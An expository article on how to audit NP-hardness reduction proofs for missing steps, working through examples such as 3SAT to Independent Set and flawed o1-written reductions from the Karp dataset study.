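# Checking AI-written proofs of NP-hardness for missing steps

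## What an NP-hardness proof has to establish

An NP-hardness proof shows that a computational problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes many practical scheduling, routing, packing and logic problems. Researchers have published such proofs since the early 1970s, usually to show that a search for a fast and exact algorithm is unlikely to succeed. Language models now write them too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal model, including a hardness theorem about lattices, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recount in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. Some machine-written proofs, like some human ones, contain false statements. Others contain only true statements but lack a step, and a reader can catch the omission only by knowing which steps a complete proof has.

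### Problems, witnesses and reductions

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given form. Each input is called an instance, and it is a yes-instance or a no-instance depending on the answer. In the problem Independent Set, an instance is a graph (a collection of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them) together with a number $k$. The question is whether the graph has $k$ vertices, no two of which share an edge. The lecture notes *NP-Completeness* (Mount, 2025) give the example of a party where the vertices are friends, an edge joins two who do not get along, and the host wants to invite $k$ people without inviting any such pair.

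The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, so the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short witness (often called a certificate) that an algorithm can use to verify the answer in polynomial time. For Independent Set, the witness is the set of $k$ vertices, and the algorithm checks every pair for an edge. Finding the set may take far longer than checking it. The definition doesn't require a witness for a no answer.

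A reduction from a source problem to a target problem is a polynomial-time function that turns every instance of the source into an instance of the target with the same answer. An NP-hard problem is one to which all problems in NP reduce, and the NP-hard problems that themselves belong to NP are the NP-complete ones. Although NP contains infinitely many problems, one reduction is enough to prove that a problem B is NP-hard, provided it starts from a problem A already known to be NP-hard. If every problem in NP reduces to A, and A reduces to B, then every problem in NP reduces to B.

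The chain of reductions has to start with a problem proved NP-hard directly. Stephen Cook gave the first such proof, for satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. As Mount sketches the idea, any problem in NP has a program that checks witnesses. One can express that program's run on a fixed input as a logic circuit, and the circuit as a formula whose variables include the bits of the unknown witness. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a witness exists.

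A reduction from problem A to problem B transfers hardness only from A to B. Suppose the reduction is a function $f$ that takes at most $n^a$ steps on an input of length $n$. Its output has at most $n^a$ symbols, since an algorithm writes at most one symbol per step. If B had an algorithm that took $m^b$ steps on inputs of length $m$, applying $f$ and running that algorithm on the result would solve A in at most about $n^a + n^{ab}$ steps, which is also polynomial. So if A has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does B.

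Reducing the new problem to a known hard one does not prove that the new problem is hard. It only gives a roundabout way to solve the new problem, as the online textbook OpenDSA's *NP-Completeness Proofs* warns, and there may also be an easy way. For example, the problem of deciding whether a road map has a route shorter than 100 miles between two towns is in NP, so it reduces to satisfiability by Cook's theorem, but navigation devices solve it quickly.

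NP-hardness compares the difficulty of problems and does not establish a running time. Nobody has yet proved that P and NP differ, though the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds that they do at 96 percent on 24 November. An NP-hard problem also does not necessarily require exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, in time that grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many more precise lower bounds depended, but it did not affect NP-hardness proofs because none of them relies on that conjecture.

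### The seven obligations

Unpacked, the definitions give a list of separate facts that a reduction proof must establish before its conclusion follows. These are its proof obligations.

1. The source problem is already known to be NP-hard.
2. The reduction runs from the source to the target.
3. The map covers every instance of the source, odd and degenerate ones included.
4. The map runs in polynomial time, and the instance it builds has polynomial size.
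5. Forward direction: if the source instance has answer yes, so has the constructed instance.
6. Converse direction: if the constructed instance has answer yes, so had the source instance.
7. The conclusion that follows from the other six is the theorem stated.

Teaching material usually gives a shorter list. *CS 6363.003.21S Lecture 22* (2021), from a graduate course at the University of Texas at Dallas, has three items, which correspond to the polynomial-time map and the two directions. The remaining obligations depend on things outside the construction. A reader checks the first against the literature and the last against the statement of the theorem.

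Students often trip over the word "direction", which has two uses here. The map goes one way, from source to target. The proof that the map preserves answers goes both ways, between a source instance and the instance built from it. The Dallas lecture suggests thinking of both halves as algorithms that act on witnesses. The forward half converts any witness for the source instance into a witness for the constructed one, and the converse half converts any witness for the constructed instance back. (In work on approximation, where the task is to show that even a roughly right answer is hard to find, the usual names are completeness for the forward direction and soundness for the converse.)

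The two directions are seldom equally difficult. In the forward direction, the prover can choose a convenient witness, the one the construction was designed around. The proof of the converse must cover every witness the constructed instance admits, including ones the designer did not anticipate. The converse is equivalent to saying that no-instances map to no-instances, but a no-instance has no witness to work from, so proofs almost always start from an arbitrary witness for the constructed instance and work back to one for the original instance.

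### 3SAT to Independent Set, on two clauses

In 3SAT an instance is a formula of a restricted shape. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins exactly three literals by "or", and the formula joins its clauses by "and". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. DiCicco, Worden and colleagues (2026), in *The Karp Dataset of NP-Hardness Reductions*, use this two-clause example:

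$$(x \lor \neg y \lor z) \land (\neg x \lor y \lor w)$$

The standard reduction builds a graph from such a formula and sets $k$ to the number of clauses. For each clause, it adds a triangle whose vertices are labelled with the clause's three literals. It then joins every vertex labelled with a variable to every vertex labelled with that variable's negation; these are the conflict edges. Each triangle is a gadget, a small piece of the constructed instance that represents a piece of the source, here a clause. For the example, the reduction gives six vertices, six triangle edges, two conflict edges (one between $x$ and $\neg x$, one between $\neg y$ and $y$) and $k = 2$.

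*Obligations 1 and 2, a hard source and the right direction.* 3SAT is NP-hard because Cook's theorem covers formulas of this restricted shape, and the reduction runs in the right direction because it starts from a formula and ends with a graph. The choice of source is easy to overlook because the construction works whether or not the source is hard. If the clauses had two literals each and single edges replaced the triangles, every other step would still be correct, but the proof would not show hardness, since satisfiability with two literals per clause has a polynomial-time algorithm.

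*Obligation 3* is that the reduction must work for every instance. The rules apply to any formula of the required shape. If a clause contains both $x$ and $\neg x$, its triangle already joins those two vertices, so the conflict rule adds no new edge. Mount stresses that the translation must work without knowing whether the formula is satisfiable, and considers a construction likely to be mistaken if it handles some literals differently because of the expected answer.

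*Obligation 4, time and size.* A formula with $m$ clauses gives $3m$ vertices. Comparing all pairs of vertices finds the conflict edges, and there are fewer than $9m^2/2$ pairs, so both the running time and the size of the graph are polynomial. Authors tend to deal with this obligation quickly. Mount calls it "an easy programming exercise", and *The Karp Dataset* (DiCicco, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 90 written-out reductions, omits it from every proof and says so. The Dallas lecture gives the time as $O(n)$ without defining $n$. If $n$ is the length of the formula, this is too low, because a single variable that appears plain in half of the clauses and negated in the other half produces $m^2/4$ conflict edges. The theorem still holds, since quadratic time is polynomial.

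*Obligation 5, forward direction.* Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. Every clause then contains at least one true literal, so we can pick one per clause and take the corresponding $k$ vertices. No triangle edge joins two of them, since we picked only one vertex from each triangle, and no conflict edge does, since a variable and its negation are never both true. In the example, let $x$, $y$ and $w$ be true and $z$ false. The only true literal in the first clause is $x$, and the true literals in the second are $y$ and $w$. Picking $x$ and $y$ gives an independent set of size 2.

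*Obligation 6, converse direction.* Let $S$ be an arbitrary independent set of size $k$. The three vertices of each triangle are all adjacent, so $S$ has at most one vertex in each triangle. Since $S$ has $k$ vertices and there are $k$ triangles, it has exactly one in each. The conflict edges prevent $S$ from containing both a variable and its negation, so one assignment can make all the literals in $S$ true. Variables that do not occur in $S$ may take either value. Every clause then has a true literal, so the formula is satisfied.

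The example is small enough to check exhaustively. There are nine ways to choose one vertex from each triangle. The two conflict edges rule out two of them, and each of the other seven leads to a satisfying assignment. For instance, choosing $z$ and $w$ leaves $x$ and $y$ unassigned, and all four ways of assigning them satisfy the formula.

*Obligation 7, the theorem stated.* The reduction proves that Independent Set is NP-hard on general graphs. If the theorem is about NP-completeness, the text must also show that the problem is in NP, which takes one sentence using the witness described earlier. The reduction would not prove a theorem about planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, because nothing in the construction prevents the conflict edges from crossing.

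### False statements and missing ones

The $O(n)$ in the Dallas lecture is stated explicitly, so a reader who doubts it can refute it by writing down a formula that contradicts it (on the natural reading of $n$). An error of omission, the absence of a needed step, leaves no false statement to refute. If the paragraph on the converse direction were deleted from the proof above, every remaining sentence would still be true. The text would still open with a construction and argue from it, and it could close with "hence Independent Set is NP-hard". Only a reader who already has the list of obligations, or long experience of such proofs, would notice that the converse is missing.

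DiCicco, Worden and colleagues show a model's attempt at this reduction, in which the model turned each clause into a triangle and then wrote "Add edges to avoid conflicts". The attempt reads well and contains nothing false, but it failed their check because it lacked the details of the conflict edges between a variable and its negation and gave no bound on the size of the output. A partial reduction is a text like this one, which meets some of the obligations but is presented as if it meets them all. *The Karp Dataset* also omits the polynomial-time argument from its proofs, but it states the omission, so a reader knows what remains to be done.

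Missing steps differ in what they imply about the underlying mathematics, and in the worst case the map is wrong. For example, without the conflict edges, the construction fails on the formula whose eight clauses cover every way of negating or not negating $x$, $y$ and $z$. This formula is unsatisfiable because each assignment makes exactly one clause false. The altered map sends it to eight unconnected triangles with $k = 8$, and choosing one vertex from each triangle gives an independent set of size 8. The map has turned a no-instance into a yes-instance, so better writing cannot fix the proof. The two-clause example would not have exposed this fault, because its answer is yes with or without the conflict edges.

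Even when the map is right, the proof can have a gap, a necessary step whose justification is absent or insufficient. Suppose the map keeps the conflict edges and the converse direction reads as follows: $S$ contains one vertex from each triangle; make those literals true; every clause then has a true literal, so the formula is satisfied. This is not a proof, because it never uses the conflict edges and so would apply equally well to the altered map, for which the conclusion is false. The missing fact is that $S$ never contains both a variable and its negation, which can be justified here in one sentence. In a harder reduction, the repair may need a new idea, or trying to write it may reveal that the map was wrong.

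The mildest case is a proof that is correct but compressed. In proving the converse for this reduction, Mount infers that some assignment makes all the literals from $S$ true, but does not mention the variables that $S$ leaves out. The Dallas lecture explicitly gives those variables arbitrary values. Any competent reader can restore that step, and doing so doesn't change the claim.

### Four verdicts

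A reviewer who reads an instruction to add edges that avoid conflicts cannot yet tell whether the model worked out the right edges and described them badly, or never worked out any particular edges. The report therefore has to record how much the reviewer has established, as well as what seems wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki, who examined 18 assessments of the OpenAI results, sort the possible outcomes into four verdicts. The third column below applies these verdicts to the reduction from 3SAT.

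| Verdict | What it means | In the reduction from 3SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | Someone has established a false statement, an invalid inference or a violated hypothesis, or has a counterexample that others can reproduce | The map without conflict edges, shown wrong by the eight-clause formula |
| Unresolved proof gap | A necessary step lacks the justification that an independent reader would need to verify it | The converse that never uses the conflict edges |
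| Expository omission | A derivation is compressed or absent, and a reader can recover it without changing the claim | No mention of the variables outside $S$ |
| Verification incomplete | The checking did not go deep enough to support a judgement either way | A reviewer read the construction and the forward direction, then stopped |

A critic who claims a confirmed error must produce the counterexample or the false line and test it against the actual manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki record an objection that its author withdrew because a PDF conversion had dropped an overbar, turning a probability of failure into a probability of success. The line between a gap and an expository omission is less clear because it depends on what a competent reader can be expected to fill in. Critics can settle a dispute about it by writing the step out. If the step works as expected, it was an expository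 omission, but if the attempt ends in a counterexample, the verdict becomes a confirmed error.

Unlike the other three verdicts, "verification incomplete" describes the review and does not judge the proof. It is also the verdict reviewers are most likely to mistake for approval, because "no error found" sounds like a result. When the suspected fault is an omission, "no error found" is weak evidence unless the reviewer also lists which obligations they looked for and where in the text they found each one.

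## When the converse direction is missing

The converse is the part of a reduction proof most likely to have a gap, but it is seldom missing entirely. Proofs generally include some argument for both directions of the "if and only if". The gap is usually a missing step within the converse, where the argument should handle witnesses the author did not consider.

### Unintended witnesses

In the forward direction, the author can choose which witness to build, but the converse has to handle every witness the constructed instance admits. In a reduction from 3SAT to a graph problem, the forward direction starts from a satisfying assignment and builds, say, a set of vertices in the constructed graph. The converse starts from any set of vertices that fits the target problem's definition, whether or not it came from an assignment. An unintended witness is one that fits the definition but doesn't correspond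 to anything the author planned.

University of Washington's *P vs. NP and Reductions*, a set of lecture slides, has a very small example. The task is to find out whether two colours suffice to colour a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, using an algorithm that answers the same question for three colours. Suppose we pass the graph to that algorithm unchanged. The forward direction holds, because a colouring with two colours is also a colouring with three that leaves one unused. The converse fails on a triangle, which needs all three. The lecture's remedy is to add one vertex and join it to all the others. The new vertex takes a colour for itself and leaves two for the rest, and the triangle becomes four mutually adjacent vertices, which three colours cannot handle. (Two-colouring is easy, so this reduction proves nothing about hardness.)

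The forward direction doesn't need the extra vertex, and it doesn't need much of a typical construction either. In the reduction from 3SAT to Independent Set, only the converse needs the edges. If we deleted them all, a satisfying assignment would still give $k$ vertices with no edge between them. A correct proof of the forward direction is therefore no evidence that the gadgets work. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University tell students to be bold with penalties when they design a reduction, because harsher consequences for an undesired choice make the "if and only if" easier to prove.

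*NP-Hardness* (Erickson, 2016) shows how to rule out unintended witnesses in a harder case, a reduction from Vertex Cover to Hamiltonian Cycle on directed graphs. Vertex Cover asks for $k$ vertices that together touch every edge of a graph. Hamiltonian Cycle asks for a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once. Each edge $uv$ of the source graph becomes a gadget of four vertices, with an entrance and an exit on each of $u$'s and $v$'s sides. By design, a route that enters on $u$'s side can go straight to $u$'s exit or first pass through $v$'s entrance and then $v$'s exit. The same holds with $u$ and $v$ swapped.

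But the definition of a Hamiltonian cycle doesn't require the route to leave on the side where it entered. Suppose it arrives at $u$'s entrance, crosses to $v$'s entrance, continues to $v$'s exit and leaves from there. It still has to visit $u$'s exit, but the only edges into that vertex come from $u$'s entrance and $v$'s exit, and the route has already left both by other edges. A similar argument rules out the other irregular passages. Erickson can then list the possible passages (straight through on both sides, or a detour from either side), take an arbitrary Hamiltonian cycle, and construct a vertex cover from it. The forward direction doesn't need this list, because there the author chooses which passages to use, so a writer who has just finished that direction can easily forget that the converse needs it.

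### The Karp dataset experiment

In January 2025, DiCicco and colleagues tested whether language models could write such proofs, and knew of no earlier study that had. Their collection of 90 reductions draws on textbooks, research papers and the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The written-out proofs average about 2,000 characters and follow a fixed template that defines the map precisely, then proves the forward direction, then the converse.

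The experiment used two sets of eight reductions. The test set came from the collection and was at the level of undergraduate homework. The researchers added a harder challenge set from outside the collection after OpenAI's o1, which they call Strawberry, did well on the test set. They also tested Meta's Llama 70B-Instruct and LlamaReduce, a version of that model they trained further on the collection. They excluded the test set from this training when evaluating LlamaReduce on it. One graduate student in theoretical computer science graded every answer. A completely wrong answer scored 0, a construction with significant but fixable flaws scored 1, and a fully or nearly correct reduction scored 2.

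| Model | Average on the test set | Average on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Llama | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| LlamaReduce | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The o1 model earned full marks on five of the eight homework problems and on two of the eight harder ones. The ranking of the models is plausible, but the problem sets are too small to support much more. One point on one problem moves an average by 0.125, which is the entire gap between LlamaReduce and Llama on the challenge set. The paper is also inconsistent about what it tested, since the test set listed in an appendix shares only four reductions with the table of scores.

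These results no longer show what models can do. Early in 2026, DiCicco and colleagues concluded in conference slides that current models lacked the compositional reasoning that reductions require, but research papers made that judgement out of date within the year. For *Provably Good Prim-Dijkstra Revisited* (2026), published in July, the author gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the definition of a circuit-routing problem and asked it to construct an NP-completeness proof and audit that proof adversarially. The author then reconstructed the proofs. In August, *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) took its test problems from papers at the leading theory conferences. In October, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) credited GPT 5.5 Pro with the construction behind one of its theorems, after the human authors had explored similar reductions.

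*Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026), a result from November, studies how to split a graph's vertices into $k$ groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups. Under one researcher's direction, Claude found the gadgets and derived the criterion for soundness, which is the approximation version of the converse.

Reductions in current research still have to rule out unintended witnesses. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) gives a reduction showing that deciding whether a given candidate wins under a particular voting rule is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. Since 2008, researchers had known only that this problem was NP-hard and solvable in polynomial memory.

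In that construction, a candidate wins exactly when a certain graph has a path from the candidate back to a fixed vertex. The graph comes from a tournament, in which every two vertices have an edge between them, so each vertex the designer adds gets an edge to or from every existing vertex. These edges can create what Dickey and Terzoglou call "unintended paths", and they insert a two-vertex "shield" to separate the parts of the construction that should influence an answer from those that should not.

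The older failures remain useful because DiCicco and colleagues printed two of o1's answers in full, with the marker's verdict, and both are short enough to work through by hand. Each prompt included a template with a labelled space for the converse. The template supplied the opening sentence (suppose the constructed instance contains a witness of size $k'$) and the closing one (thus the original contains a witness of size $k$), so the model only had to fill in the middle. Both answers therefore contain a paragraph that begins and ends as a converse should.

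### Clique to Balanced Biclique

A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge, and Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph $G$ has a clique of size $k$. Balanced Biclique is about bipartite graphs, whose vertices are split into two sides, $A$ and $B$, with edges only between the two sides. A balanced biclique has the same number of vertices from each side, and every chosen vertex in $A$ is joined to every chosen vertex in $B$.

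The o1 model's map uses the vertices of $G$ as side $A$ and a copy $v'$ of each vertex $v$ as side $B$. For every edge $uv$ of $G$, the map adds the edges $uv'$ and $vu'$.

The answer's proof of the converse starts with a biclique with $k$ vertices $A'$ on one side and $k$ vertices $B'$ on the other, and concludes that $A'$ is a clique in $G$. The argument is that for any two vertices $u$ and $v$ in $A'$, the copies $u'$ and $v'$ lie in $B'$, so the edge $uv'$ exists and therefore $uv$ is an edge of $G$.

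The error is in the clause that places $u'$ and $v'$ in $B'$. The definition of a biclique doesn't involve copies, so $B'$ may consist of the copies of different vertices. DiCicco and colleagues call such a biclique "misaligned" and give the graph $K_{3,3}$ as a counterexample. Its vertices form two groups, 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, with every vertex of the first group joined to every vertex of the second and no other edges. Any three vertices include two from the same group, which are not joined, so $K_{3,3}$ has no clique of size 3. Yet in the constructed graph, 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to $4'$, $5'$ and $6'$. These six vertices form a balanced biclique with three on each side, so the map turns a no-instance into a yes-instance.

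The marker gave this answer 0 and called the construction a well-known naive reduction, "somewhat convincing, but completely incorrect". The other two models also scored 0 on the problem.

The printed answer has two more faults that are not in the verdict. The first is that the construction sets the target size to $k' = k$, while the proof uses a biclique of size $2k$. If size counts the chosen vertices on both sides together, the argument requires $2k$.

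The second problem is that the constructed graph lacks edges the proof needs. The forward direction relies on every vertex of a clique $C$ on side $A$ being joined to every copy of a vertex of $C$ on side $B$. That includes an edge from each vertex to its own copy, but the map creates edges only from edges of $G$, and no edge of $G$ joins a vertex to itself. Let $G$ be a single edge $ab$ and let $k = 2$. The answer is yes, because $\{a, b\}$ is a clique. But the constructed graph consists of two separate edges, $ab'$ and $ba'$, and has no biclique with two vertices on each side, so the supposedly easy forward direction fails too.

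Someone could defend the answer by taking $k' = k$ literally and counting vertices on both sides. The single edge is then not a counterexample, because $a$ and $b'$ form a biclique with two vertices in total, but a triangle with $k = 3$ is. Its constructed graph is a hexagon, where no two vertices on the same side share two neighbours, so the largest balanced biclique is one edge with two vertices. $K_{3,3}$ refutes the converse whether $k'$ counts the vertices on each side or in total.

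The missing edges also affect the converse. A biclique containing both a vertex $u$ and its copy $u'$ would need the edge $uu'$, which the construction never includes. The proof therefore relies on a biclique that cannot exist in this graph.

Both of these faults are easy to fix by setting $k' = 2k$ and joining each vertex to its own copy. The forward direction then becomes correct. But $K_{3,3}$ still refutes the converse, because adding edges cannot destroy a biclique. The patched version is the more dangerous of the two, since a reader who checks the forward direction carefully will find nothing wrong. (An exhaustive search over small graphs would catch it.)

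A correct reduction from Clique needs a different map. Let $G$ have $n$ vertices, and let $2 \le k \le n$. Put the vertices of $G$ on side $A$ and the *edges* of $G$ on side $B$, and join a vertex to an edge whenever the vertex is not one of its endpoints. If $G$ has a clique $C$ of size $k$, the $n - k$ vertices outside $C$ are all joined to the $\binom{k}{2}$ edges inside $C$, which gives a biclique. Let $t$ be the larger of these two numbers. If the biclique has fewer than $t$ vertices on one side, add the missing number to that side of the graph, each joined to every vertex on the opposite side, so that the biclique has $t$ vertices on each side. Isolated vertices can then be added to make the two sides of the whole graph equal in size.

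For the converse, take any biclique with $t$ vertices on each side. Apart from the extras, it contains at least $n - k$ vertices of $G$ and at least $\binom{k}{2}$ edges of $G$, and none of those edges touches any of those vertices. The edges therefore all lie among the remaining vertices of $G$, of which there are at most $k$. At most $k$ vertices can have $\binom{k}{2}$ edges among them only if there are exactly $k$ vertices and every two are adjacent, so they form a clique. This counting applies to every biclique of this size, not just the ones the designer had in mind. If $G$ is $K_{3,3}$ and $k = 3$, the biclique would have to leave out three vertices with three edges among them, but any three vertices of $K_{3,3}$ have at most two edges among them, so no such biclique exists.

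### Independent Set to Induced Matching

A matching is a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint. It is an induced matching if no edge of the graph connects two different matching edges. Induced Matching is the problem of deciding whether a graph has an induced matching of $k$ edges.

Here the o1 model replaced each vertex $v$ of the source graph $G$ with two vertices, $u_v$ and $w_v$, joined by an edge. For every edge $ab$ of $G$, it joined both vertices of $a$'s pair to both vertices of $b$'s pair. It set $k' = k$. The forward direction is correct. Given an independent set $S$, the edges $u_v w_v$ for $v$ in $S$ share no endpoints, and no edge connects any two of them because no two vertices of $S$ are adjacent in $G$.

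The converse starts from an induced matching $M$ of size $k$ and defines

$$S = \{v : u_v w_v \in M\}.$$

The answer then correctly argues that $S$ is independent, since an edge of $G$ between two vertices of $S$ would produce edges between the endpoints of different matching edges. It concludes that $S$ is an independent set of size $k$, but the step showing that $S$ has $k$ elements is missing.

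Let $G$ again be a single edge $ab$, now with $k = 1$. The constructed graph has four vertices, $u_a$, $w_a$, $u_b$ and $w_b$, and all six possible edges. Each edge is an induced matching of size 1. Two of them, $u_a w_a$ and $u_b w_b$, lie within a pair, and the proof converts them to $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$. The other four run between the pairs. DiCicco and colleagues call an edge like $u_a w_b$ "crossed" and observe that if $M$ contains only crossed edges, then $S$ may be empty. The edges $u_a u_b$ and $w_a w_b$ also give an empty $S$. The empty set is independent, so the answer's argument for independence holds, but the set does not have the required size of 1.

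The map is correct, and the missing argument is short. For each edge $e$ in the matching $M$, choose one endpoint $x_e$, and let $v_e$ be the vertex of $G$ whose pair contains $x_e$. Let $S$ be the set of all $v_e$. An edge within a pair has only one possible $v_e$, and for an edge between two pairs either choice works.

To see that $S$ is an independent set of size $k$, take two different edges $e$ and $f$ of $M$. Their chosen endpoints $x_e$ and $x_f$ are different vertices, because matching edges share no endpoint. If $v_e$ and $v_f$ were the same vertex of $G$, then $x_e$ and $x_f$ would be the two members of one pair, which are joined by the construction. If $v_e$ and $v_f$ were adjacent in $G$, the construction would join $x_e$ and $x_f$ as well. Either way, an edge would connect endpoints of two different matching edges, which cannot happen in an induced matching. So the $k$ edges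 of $M$ give $k$ different vertices of $G$, no two adjacent.

DiCicco and colleagues suggest essentially the same repair, which is to replace each crossed edge with an uncrossed one and note that the matching keeps its size. They scored the answer 1, the mark for a construction with fixable flaws, and wrote that the model's version was not correct. That verdict conflates the construction with its proof. The construction needs no change, and it is simpler than the standard reduction published by Kathie Cameron in 1989, which uses long paths where the model used single edges. Under the four verdicts, the biclique answer contains a confirmed error, while the matching answer has a proof gap that a reader can close in a paragraph.

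### What a counterexample can expose

The graph $K_{3,3}$ is a counterexample to the biclique map because the source and the constructed instance have different answers. The matching map has no such counterexample, as the repaired proof shows. If a reviewer could compare answers on every graph with up to a million vertices, the answers would always match. This would be evidence for the theorem, but not evidence that the written proof was complete, because the answers would match whether or not the proof had a gap.

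The single edge with $k = 1$ is a different kind of counterexample. Both answers are yes, so the map passes, but the recipe for turning a witness for the constructed graph back into a witness for the original fails. A checker can find this failure only by running the recipe, so the proof has to state one. If the proof has only "the converse is similar" in its place, the checker can't run this test.

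In *Problem Reductions at Scale*, Pan, An and Liu (2026) used AI agents to program a library of 265 reductions. They required every entry to include such a recipe as an inverse map, a function that converts solutions of the target back into solutions of the source. Their tests solve a small constructed instance, convert the solution back and compare it with a direct solution of the original. Applied to the matching answer on a single edge, such a test catches the gap only if the solver happens to return one of the four edges between the pairs. If the solver returns $u_a w_a$, the recipe works and the test passes. Pan and colleagues leave humans to verify correctness.

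DiCicco and colleagues found that the models of the time could not evaluate reductions, and they too hoped for automatic checking. Someone has to read the argument to check a converse written in ordinary prose.

### Questions to put to a converse

The first step is to work out what an arbitrary witness looks like from the definition of the target problem alone, before looking at how the gadgets are meant to behave. A balanced biclique is any $k$ vertices on one side and any $k$ on the other, provided all the edges between them are present. An induced matching is any $k$ edges, anywhere in the graph, such that no two share an endpoint or are joined by another edge. It helps to draw one or two witnesses that look wrong, such as a route that enters a gadget on one side and leaves on the other.

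The reader should then look for the first sentence that assumes the witness has a property the definition doesn't guarantee. In the biclique answer, it is the clause that puts $u'$ and $v'$ in $B'$. In the matching answer, it is the definition of $S$, which accounts only for edges of the form $u_v w_v$. These assumptions are easy to miss when vertices are named after their intended roles, because a phrase like "the corresponding vertex" then seems to refer to something already established.

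Assuming that a witness has a particular shape is legitimate if the proof justifies it. Erickson's list of passages shows that no Hamiltonian cycle can have any other shape, while swapping crossed edges for uncrossed ones shows that a badly shaped matching can always be replaced by a well-shaped one of the same size. If the proof does neither, the reader should take witnesses that lack the assumed shape, convert them as the proof describes, and check that the results meet every requirement of the source problem, including size.

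## Skipped cases and unchecked conditions in the construction

A proof can correctly handle every witness it considers and still fail because the construction is incomplete. The construction may omit an equation needed to exclude a useless solution, or define no output for a formula with no clauses. Such omissions often occur where a short phrase says that a condition holds, but the author checked it off the page or never checked it.

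### Phrases that stand in for a check

Before writing "similarly", an author should list the facts used in the first case and find a counterpart for each in the second. The algorithm in Martin's *NP-Hardness of Ideal Lattice Problems* (2026) adjusts a matrix one entry at a time, first an off-diagonal entry $a_j$ and then a diagonal entry $b_j$, and the proof must show that a short search finds a suitable value for each. Martin calls the argument for $b_j$ nearly identical to the one for $a_j$, then goes through the differences, one of which doubles an upper bound. The original bound is small enough in every dimension from 2 up, but the doubled one only from 5 up. Writing only "similarly" would have left dimensions 2, 3 and 4 unproved, so Martin treats them separately with sharper estimates.

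A claim that holds in one case can fail in another. Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explains a hardness theorem about lattices, which are regular grids of points generated by adding and subtracting fixed vectors. One step turns a code, a set of strings of numbers modulo a prime $p$, into a lattice. For $p = 2$, the squared distance from a target to the lattice equals the number of positions where the target differs from the nearest codeword. This also holds for $p = 3$ but fails for $p = 5$. If the strings have length one, the only codeword is 0, and the target is 2, then the target differs from the codeword in one position. But the lattice consists of the multiples of 5, and the nearest one to 2 is 0, at squared distance 4. Gao gives this counterexample and proves only the two inequalities that the reduction needs.

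A proof may use "without loss of generality" for an assumption about the source instance or about the witness. If the assumption is about the instance, it is part of the reduction, so an algorithm must be able to put every instance into the assumed form in polynomial time without changing its answer. An assumption about the witness requires only that a witness of the assumed form exists whenever any witness does, as when we swapped crossed edges for uncrossed ones in an induced matching.

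Suppose a reduction from Independent Set begins "without loss of generality, the graph is connected". For $k \ge 2$, the author can justify this by adding a vertex joined to all the others. The new vertex connects the graph and cannot belong to an independent set of two or more vertices, so the answer stays the same. Keeping only the largest connected piece would not work, because the $k$ vertices may be spread over several pieces. Often the justification takes half a line. In *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓ_p Norm*, Hair and Sahai (2026) prove that two polynomials have no common factor. They assume that neither is the constant 1, and add that 1 has no factor in common with any polynomial.

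### An equation that looks redundant

Gao's exposition starts by turning a 3SAT formula into quadratic equations. Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. The equation $x^2 - x = 0$ then forces a variable to be 0 or 1. A literal has the value $x$, or $1 - x$ if it is negated, and a clause with literal values $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$ is true exactly when $(1-\ell_1)(1-\ell_2)(1-\ell_3) = 0$. That product has degree three. To bring the degree down to two, Gao gives each clause an auxiliary variable $u$ and two equations:

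$$u - (1-\ell_1)(1-\ell_2) = 0, \qquad u(1-\ell_3) = 0.$$

The next stage of the construction works with products of pairs of coordinates, so every term must have degree exactly two. Gao therefore adds a coordinate $z_0$ that takes the place of the constant 1. A literal becomes $L = x$ or $L = z_0 - x$, and the equations become

$$z_0u - (z_0-L_1)(z_0-L_2) = 0, \qquad u(z_0-L_3) = 0, \qquad x^2 - z_0x = 0.$$

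Setting $z_0 = 1$ gives back the original system. The all-zero vector always solves the new system, so the question is whether it has a nonzero solution.

The third equation applies to every variable, including the auxiliary ones, for which it looks redundant. In the original system, $u$ equals a product of zeros and ones, so it is already 0 or 1. An author who wanted a shorter system might well drop the equation for the auxiliary variables.

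Suppose we do, and we set one auxiliary variable to 1 and everything else, including $z_0$, to 0. Every $L$ is then 0. For the clause with $u = 1$, the first equation becomes $0 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0 = 0$ and the second becomes $1 \cdot (0 - 0) = 0$. Every term in the remaining equations is 0. This vector therefore solves the system for every formula that has a three-literal clause, whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the map sends every such formula to a yes-instance.

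For the earlier counterexample, the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses on three variables, the full system has 27 equations, of which 16 come from the clauses and 11 force variables to be 0 or 1. Only the eight that force auxiliary variables to be 0 or 1 are missing, but without them the degenerate vector satisfies all 19 remaining equations.

The omitted equation rules out this vector, because $u^2 - z_0u = 1 - 0 \ne 0$. More generally, if $z_0 = 0$, the equation makes the square of every variable 0, so the whole vector is 0. Every nonzero solution therefore has $z_0 \ne 0$. Dividing all coordinates by $z_0$ gives a solution with $z_0 = 1$, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the clause equations make every clause true. The equation for $u$ was redundant until the extra coordinate was added. After a change of form like this one, a reader should recheck any condition that the author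 dropped earlier.

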